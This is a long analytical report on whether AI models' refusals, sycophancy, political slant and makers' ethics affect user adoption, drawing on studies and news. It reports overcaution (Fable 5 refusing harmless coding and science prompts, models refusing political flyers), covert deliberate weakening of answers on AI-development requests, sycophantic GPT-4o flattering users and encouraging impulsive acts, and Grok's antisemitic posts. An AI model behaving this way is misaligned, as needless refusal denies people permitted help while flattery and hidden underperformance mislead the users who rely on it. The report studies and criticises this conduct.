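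In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how 480 people in the United States responded to different styles of refusal. Each participant rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. The requests sounded harmless, and the researchers told participants to imagine a good or bad motive for each one. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a group of people.

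The researchers had GPT-4o write five replies to every request:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that suggested a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gave general information but left out usable details, without mentioning that it was holding anything back
- full compliance

Participants rated full answers highest, whatever motive they imagined. Flat refusals got the lowest ratings, including for willingness to use the assistant again. Partial compliance was the best-rated alternative to a full answer, and it lowered every positive measure by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. How well the reply matched people's expectations explained far more of the variation in ratings than the imagined motive did.

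These are stated intentions about single, prewritten replies to requests that weren't the participants' own. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants kept the assigned motive in mind. But the ranking agrees with the votes in Pasch's study, where real users strongly preferred a qualified answer to a refusal.

Developers seem to have made little use of partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they used it less often than other types of refusal. They also found that reward models, which score replies during training to teach a model which ones to prefer, often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any refusal. A developer could therefore make its model more popular by changing how the model refuses, without changing how often.

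A deliberately vague answer risks misleading the user about what the model can do. Participants rated each reply immediately, so the experiment didn't measure how they would feel if they later learned that the assistant had held back on purpose. Anthropic's customers were in that position in June 2026.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The company had previously considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software. To make the release safe, it added classifiers, separate programs that screen each prompt before the model answers. These checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of advanced AI.

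If a classifier flagged a prompt about cybersecurity or biology in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up their software to retry with the older model.

Under the rule for AI development, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the reply and did not tell the user. The company disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a backlash began within hours. Critics said a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling".

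*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) described other customers' complaints that they couldn't get answers to harmless questions. Anthropic had warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch such requests, and promised to reduce the errors.

By the following day, Anthropic had apologised for the hidden limits and said that it would make them visible. Requests about AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for gaps, so it has to be robust. The company said that a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives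 (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake). It told Goldman that, with the limits now visible, users might see more of these over-refusals while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic gave two estimates of how often its safeguards would affect people, but they measure different things. The newsletter The Batch collected other figures from independent testers in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026).

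| Rate | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.03% of traffic | Anthropic | Use affected by the hidden limits on AI development |
| Less than 5% of sessions | Anthropic | Sessions in which any of the classifiers triggered, on average |
| About 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company | Tasks in its general index that Opus 4.8 answered instead |
| About 35% of tasks | Testers running Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that Fable 5 refused |
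| Nearly 100% of questions | Vals AI, another testing company | Biology and cybersecurity questions that Fable 5 refused |

The first figure is small partly because it covers a single type of request. The second counts whole sessions, and one session can include many requests. If every session had 20 requests and a classifier flagged one request in 5% of sessions, it would flag 0.25% of all requests. The testers asked harder and more scientific questions than most people do, so their figures are higher and don't show what a typical customer experienced.

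Fable 5's refusals affected some tests much more than others. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. A company choosing a model for office work could reasonably ignore the refusals, while a biology laboratory might find the model almost unusable.

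Complaints continued after the model returned from a suspension under US export rules. The news site it-daily reported in *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* (2026) that routine programming tasks were still triggering the switch to Opus 4.8. Developers said that words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in their files could set off the classifiers that cause the switch. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust, where such words are ordinary technical terms, seemed to be the worst affected.

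None of this shows that customers left. Goldman and it-daily report what critics and users said, but give no figures for cancelled accounts, lost revenue or reduced use. People who complain on Reddit may be the most committed users, and may stay because they want the product to improve. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5 beat nearly every other public model he had used by a considerable margin, which would give many people a reason to put up with refusals. Someone who received an answer from Opus 4.8 was also still using an Anthropic product.

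Even detailed usage data would be hard to interpret. Within a few weeks, Anthropic released a stronger model, required all its users to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, and then had to withdraw the model. Any of these could have changed usage. A better test would compare programmers in C or Rust with programmers in languages that rarely triggered the classifiers, before and after the launch. Both groups had access to the same new model, so if the C and Rust programmers moved to rivals faster, refusals would be a likely cause.

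The clearest effect of the episode was that Anthropic changed its policy about a day after the launch, before market share had much time to move. In the Price equation, that counts as revision rather than selection.

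## Do people stay with assistants that flatter and befriend them?

Right after a conversation, people trust a flattering assistant more than a critical one and are more likely to say they will use it again. There is much less evidence about what they do afterwards. OpenAI employees have said that test users came back more often to a flattering version of ChatGPT, but the company's own statements give no figures. When OpenAI withdrew a model that many people treated as a friend, thousands of accounts joined a protest, but studies of the protest don't show how many of those users switched to a rival.

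### How training comes to reward agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its chat models. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals track whether a reply is correct or safe, while others track whether users like it, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

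People give a thumbs-up to answers that please them as well as to answers that are right, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to flatter without anybody intending it. How far this goes depends on how much weight the ratings get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply to a business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. The flattering reply scores higher once they make up more than a third, and at half it leads 0.75 to 0.65.

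Flattery can also gain an advantage when a company chooses which version of a model to release. OpenAI gives a promising candidate to a small number of users in a randomised A/B test, then looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If flattery brings people back, a flattering candidate will do well on these measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that, it later said, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI attributed this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

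OpenAI says A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version of GPT‑4o. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. Two days after the release, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began moving everyone back to the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

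*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), gives a different picture. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its test measures but doesn't say that HH raised the return rate.

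The two accounts also differ on whether OpenAI knew about the sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. By the reporters' account, the company knew about the problem but gave more weight to the test results.

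If the employees are right, the HH test is stronger evidence than any survey, because it measured whether people returned. But we don't know how large the effect was or how long the test ran. Engineers had also been trying to improve HH's science, coding and memory, so some people may have come back because it was more useful rather than because it flattered them.

The public reaction was very different from the test result. Vocal users complained immediately, and mocking examples spread, including one in which ChatGPT praised the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". The complainers may have had different tastes from the testers. Publicity could also have changed how people saw the flattery. Testers saw only their own conversations, where praise could pass for a fair opinion of their ideas, but after the release they could see that ChatGPT was praising other users too.

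The version that OpenAI restored was also flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late-March update, which staff called GG. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users got those gains and the flattery together, so we can infer little from their continued use of GG about whether they wanted the flattery.

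In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's managers thought a colder assistant was hurting use, but weaker evidence that they were right. Turley also said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever, which could have slowed growth by itself.

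OpenAI and its critics also disagree about what a high return rate means. A spokesperson told the reporters that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, but a company still can't treat a rise in daily use as proof that its users are better off.

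### Experiments on flattery

Outside researchers can separate the effect of flattery from that of other changes in an update by giving the same model different instructions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

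In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions told one version of the assistant to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Participants who got the flattering version rated themselves 13% more likely to use the assistant again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted both its competence and its integrity more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

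The other two experiments used written replies to invented situations and found similar effects on whether people intended to return. One of them also made some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. People were more likely to want to return when the reply took their side, but its tone made no reliable difference. This suggests that agreement attracts people more than friendliness does, at least in a single reply, though the result may not hold for an assistant that someone has confided in for a year.

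Participants often called the flattering assistant objective, fair or honest, so many probably did not recognise the flattery. The preprint suggests that preferences may shift once people notice the flattery, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. That could help explain why HH did well with testers but badly in public.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a flattering assistant only with one that told people they were wrong. The results may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. The researchers left out a neutral assistant because participants often read neutral replies as mild approval.

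In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each described a personal situation and had three short exchanges with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. Participants then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

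People chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But 45.4% chose one of the other two versions, so if these choices carried over to the market, a less flattering assistant could still attract a large minority of the people who want personal advice.

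The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, comparing the three styles with one another and with no AI use. Participants with an assistant were asked to complete 12 conversations about personal matters. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but on a seven-point scale this preference was 0.37 points weaker among users of the sycophantic assistant than among users of the neutral one. Flattery may therefore increase use by drawing conversations away from other people. If every popular assistant did this equally, total use would rise without changing market shares.

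The trial provides little evidence about whether people leave. In the groups with an assistant, 15.7% of participants did not complete all the sessions, with no significant difference between the groups. But participants received payment for their time and a $10 bonus for finishing, so they had a reason to continue even with an assistant they disliked.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked whether a model's ordinary behaviour is already flattering enough. They used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four personalities. An "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, a baseline version had no special instructions, and two versions flattered the user to different degrees. They tested each version on published benchmarks, then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four.

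| Version | Sided with both people in the same quarrel | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Average exchanges per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 81.9% | 3.57 |
| Baseline | 24.6% | 59.6% | 3.38 |
| Mildly flattering | 40.7% | 44.7% | 3.41 |
| Strongly flattering | 62.7% | 8.7% | 3.28 |

Participants liked the objective version least. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.66 for respect and the strongly flattering version 4.47. The baseline had the highest averages for satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective version) and trust (4.26, against 3.73). Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

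In Naveed and Fain's study, people's conversations with the objective assistant were about as long as those with the other versions, and the small differences could be chance. This doesn't show that people would keep using the objective assistant as much as the others, because the study capped each discussion at seven exchanges and paid the participants, so nobody was deciding whether to come back. A second study, in which 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, also found no difference in the number of exchanges or in the quality of the final drafts.

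These studies suggest that making an assistant much less agreeable than its rivals will probably lower its ratings, but adding flattery to an already agreeable assistant may gain its developer little. In the HH test, however, testers came back more often to a version that was more flattering than usual, though that version had other improvements too. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the tone along with the amount of agreement, so a more tactful objective assistant might lose less approval.

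### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. People protested on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. Two researchers read them all and found that in about 27% people were attached to GPT-4o as a companion, while in 13% they described depending on it for work. Some people had named the model and mourned it as a friend. Others had built creative or business routines around it and said GPT-5 was a worse collaborator.

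Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. A language model sorted them by subject and stated reason. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% said there was no equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. All 61,846 posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten each, so they show the views of committed protesters rather than typical users.

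On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that meant 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users the company reported in October, it would be 800,000 people, more than a hundred times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. The number would be smaller if OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users.

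The figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, for several reasons:

- Most people couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.
- GPT-4o was no longer the default, so people had to select it themselves. Many users never change a default, as Anthropic found when it lowered the reasoning effort in Claude Code.
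- Choosing GPT-4o didn't guarantee an answer from it. Wu reports that in September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. These were the conversations that attached users were likely to value most.
- The count left out people who had already cancelled, and anyone who used the model only now and then was missing on the other days.
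- By January, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer, so some people who had wanted GPT-4o for its manner may have found a substitute.

Even so, the number of users at stake was probably small. If the true demand were ten times as high, at 1% of users, and three in ten of those people left for a rival, ChatGPT would lose 0.3% of its users. Revenue could fall by a much larger share, because these were mostly subscribers. If one user in twenty paid and everyone who left was a subscriber, OpenAI would lose 6% of its subscriptions.

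### What OpenAI changed, and who left

The protest affected OpenAI's products more visibly than its market share. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. The company also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers. These changes belong to the revision term of the Price equation.

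When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it claimed that its newer models met the protesters' needs, and it had an obvious reason to make that claim. But Turley's October message to staff, which was not meant for the public, also treated the new model's failure to connect with users as a business problem. Both sources suggest that complaints about coldness influenced later models, although neither shows how much of the change came from the protest rather than from competition.

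OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to subscribers for about six months and then withdrew it again. It restored the model's warm style more fully, by letting each user adjust ChatGPT's warmth. People who want a friendlier assistant therefore have less reason to leave, and ChatGPT doesn't have to be equally warm for everyone else.

There is little evidence that the protesters moved to rivals. Wu found that only 1,331 posts, or 2.32% of those with enough text to analyse, were mainly about alternatives, which included OpenAI's own API and earlier versions of the model as well as other companies' assistants. Lai found few stories of people moving elsewhere, although one protester wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini.

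Lai argues that many protesters believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. Because they couldn't recreate it on another service, they had a reason to fight for the old model rather than look for a new one. Leaving would also have meant losing saved conversations and working routines.

Neither study measured switching, though. People who posted under #Keep4o were asking OpenAI to keep the model, so those who had given up and moved on had less reason to use the hashtag. Both studies used only public posts on X, so they would have missed users who cancelled their subscriptions without posting about it. Some protesters may also have left the ChatGPT app but stayed with OpenAI by using an older version of GPT-4o that was still available through the API.

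OpenAI could answer the question from its own records. It could compare subscribers who had mostly used GPT-4o with similar subscribers who had mostly used its other models, and see which group cancelled more often after each removal. To find out whether the subscribers who cancelled went to a rival or stopped using assistants, it would need outside data, such as a panel of people who share their app use or card payments.

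## Do accusations of political bias cost a model users?

A reputation for political bias probably changes who uses a model more than how many people use it. Americans say they prefer neutral answers, but when they choose between assistants, many pick one that suits their party. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok each had a well-known scandal, and both had a much larger share of chatbot app use in January 2026 than a year earlier. But other changes could have hidden a loss of users caused by the scandals.

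People use "bias" to mean both measured slant, which researchers find by asking a model political questions, and perceived slant, which readers see in its answers. A public controversy differs from both because it can reach people who have never asked an assistant about politics.

### What tests measure and what readers see

Political questionnaires usually place the leading models left of centre, but the result depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models all leaned left on three different tests, but their answers shifted substantially when the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared responses to scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Claude refused most of these users on contested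 subjects, but it engaged with conservatives more often than with others, without agreeing with them. Conservatives who reveal their politics may therefore get different responses from those recorded in the questionnaires.

Measured political bias also depends on the format of the test. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* criticises a study that claimed ChatGPT gives only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. The study limited answers to 30 words, and the critic found that ChatGPT usually presented both sides under realistic conditions.

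Users react to what they notice, so perceived slant is the better guide to adoption. *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) is the largest study of it. The researchers put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of slant. They hid the models' names, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so the raters judged the text rather than the brand.

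*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral. They saw the second-strongest left slant in xAI's models, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI.

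The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in the new answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in future. This is only a stated intention from people who had not used the product, and the result doesn't show whether Democrats' interest changed.

Hall, one of the three researchers, reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers rated as unslanted. This may be partly because readers are less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it. Hall also cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. If that is right, most users would hear about a model's slant only through friends or the news.

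Being told that a model is biased can change how people treat it, even when its answers stay the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their own economic misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. Compared with a neutral message, a short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and warned participants argued back more. The experiment measured persuasion rather than use, and someone who distrusts ChatGPT on taxes may still use it to write letters.

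### Slant by omission

A model can also favour one side by declining to help the other. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, tested ten models for this in March 2026. Researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

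On average the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. The requests came from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking. Averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
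| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused often but evenly, while Llama 4 Maverick refused only where the law punishes criticism. Some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump. The Board could not tell whether the companies intended this or it came from the training data.

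This kind of slant probably drives few users away, because it is hard to see. Someone refused a flyer about the Thai king would have to repeat the request for other countries to notice the pattern. The people it affects most, such as exiles and activists, could move to a model that refuses nothing, but they are a small part of the market. The Board tested the models through cloud services with the extra content filters switched off, so its refusal rates may not match what people get in a chat app.

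### Do users sort by party?

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems, with or without the brand names, and then picked a system to use for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and less likely to pick Claude. Paying for accuracy did not remove the gap between the parties, which was 10.3 percentage points in an early task and 19.9 in the later, paid one.

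Most people (71%) also returned to a system they had already preferred. The share was about 77% when they could see brand names and 65% when they couldn't, based on the researchers' figures.

The gap doesn't reveal how much people care about politics. Törnberg and colleagues approximate it as

g = tanh(αd)

where g is the gap between the parties, α is how strongly users respond to political fit, and d is half the difference in political distance between the closer and the more distant model, on a scale from −1 to 1. A gap of 19.9 points fits α = 2.02 if d is 0.10, and α = 4.03 if d is 0.05. People may be reacting mildly to a clear difference or strongly to a slight one. If they react strongly, a small revision could move many of them.

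People also sorted themselves by politics when both chatbots ran on the same model. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one drawing on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. They showed 293 Americans examples of each bot's sources and let them choose. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

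A bot's political slant mattered much less once people were using it. In a companion study, 412 people had to try both bots. Correct fact-checks shifted their trust in headlines in the right direction whichever side the bot was on, and sharing the bot's politics made a negligible difference. Political preference seems to matter mainly when people choose a bot, before they find out how useful it is. Preliminary research on real behaviour by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which He and colleagues cite, found that Republican users of X tended to choose Grok over Perplexity, a rival chatbot, for fact-checks.

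As with warmth, a political slant wouldn't change a model's share if it attracted as many users as it drove away. But a model can gain share if it is the only one seen as leaning a given way. Suppose a hypothetical market is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans and has four models, three seen as left-leaning and one as right-leaning. Two in five people in each party choose by politics, and the rest spread evenly across the models. The right-leaning model gets all the Republicans who choose by politics, or 20% of the market, plus 15% from everyone else, for a total of 35%. The other three get about 22% each. The right-leaning model's developer could benefit from a reputation that would hurt it in a market with several right-leaning rivals.

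Sorting users by politics may also make the models diverge. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The paired models then chose different answers on 12% to 41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model family. In a separate test on a small model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, small differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and developers learned enough from their own customers.

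This mechanism is possible, but the study does not show that it operates in the present market. The researchers made the audiences far more lopsided than real ones are likely to be, and did not test whether users would notice the differences that training produced. Developers may also be doing this without knowing it because, as Westwood and colleagues point out in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, a company cannot tell from a like or dislike whether slant caused the reaction.

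### Gemini's pictures, February 2024

In February 2024, people who asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's Founding Fathers produced similar results, and Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Critics, many of them conservatives, took this as proof that Google had built its politics into the product.

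Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Google began restoring the feature about six months later, starting with paying subscribers.

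Neutral answers can cause scandals as well as prevent them. In the same month, Gemini drew a complaint for a text answer that left readers to decide whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Hall recounts that Google quickly fixed the problem.

It is hard to say how many users, if any, Google lost because of this. The app-tracking figures in Nolan (2026), *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, start in January 2025, eleven months after the pause, so Gemini could have lost users and regained them before then. The firm Apptopia put Gemini's share of chatbot app use at 14.7% in that month and 25.2% a year later. Nolan links the growth to a new model, Gemini 3, and to the popularity of Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, which is the kind of feature that had earlier embarrassed Google.

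Readers rated Google's models the least slanted in 2025. The company may have made them more careful about politics because of the scandal, but the ratings can't show whether that explains the result.

### Grok's posts and Grok's growth

Grok answers people in public on X, which Musk also owns. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts, removed that instruction and later apologised. It blamed a code change that for about 16 hours had left Grok prone to echoing extremist posts by X users. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

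Grok's reputation did not match its ordinary answers. Hall reports that when the slant study was rerun later that summer, Americans rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning of any major model's. But *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) later found that every model leaned liberal by default except Grok, which switched sides from issue to issue, and *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed Grok on the right and the other seven models it tested on the left. The results may differ because xAI revised the model or because the studies used different methods. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

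Grok's share of app use rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, according to Apptopia. The antisemitic posts came in July 2025, so they did not stop Grok from growing over the year. But these two figures can't show whether growth paused in July, or whether the share would have been higher without the posts.

Politics is only one possible reason for the rise. xAI launched Grok's separate iPhone app in January 2025 and an Android version soon afterwards, so many people could not yet install it at the time of the first reading. X also exposed a large audience to Grok, since anyone there could see its replies to other people's posts. Questions asked on X would not normally count as use of the Grok app, so X probably helped the app's share mostly by advertising it. xAI also released new models and features during the year, including image tools that some people used to make sexualised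 pictures of others.

Grok may also have gained share without taking users from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share fell 23.8 points, from 69.1% to 45.3%, while Grok and Gemini together gained 24.1 points. But Apptopia found that one in five users has several AI apps. If it counts those users once for each app, someone who adds Grok but keeps using ChatGPT every day still lowers ChatGPT's share.

The people most offended by the posts may have been unlikely to use Grok anyway. If Democrats were already choosing Claude or ChatGPT, xAI would have lost few customers by angering them. Apptopia's share figures aren't broken down by party, so they can't show whether Grok's audience became more Republican after July.

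## What did the 2026 ChatGPT boycott show about switching over ethics?

Millions of Americans downloaded Claude in March 2026, and some deleted ChatGPT, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military and Anthropic refused the terms it was offered. Months later, Claude still had far more users than before the dispute, but ChatGPT had lost few, and its number of American users kept growing. The boycotters were reacting to what the two companies did, and the deal did not change how either model answered the public, so the episode is only indirect evidence that a model's values and behaviour affect its adoption.

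### The agreement and the refusal

Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. In February 2026 the department threatened to drop the company unless it accepted "any lawful use" of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a full picture of anyone's life. He said that today's models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons for ever. The government ended the contract the day after his statement.

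Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI ruled out the same two uses and a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes" within existing law and policy. OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters. On 2 March, during the backlash, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, the gap Amodei had described.

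On paper, the companies' limits were similar, and they disagreed mostly about whether a contract that relied on current law would protect those limits. Many users saw a simpler contrast between a company that had refused and one that had taken its place. Some accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's position before signing, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

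The QuitGPT campaign began before the deal. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) dates it to early February, when people started organising on Reddit and Instagram. Their other complaints included a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a fundraising group that supports Donald Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Some of the people who left that weekend may already have wanted to leave before the deal prompted them to.

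### One weekend of app data

The best-known figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. The other US figures are also changes from one day to the next:

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
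|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
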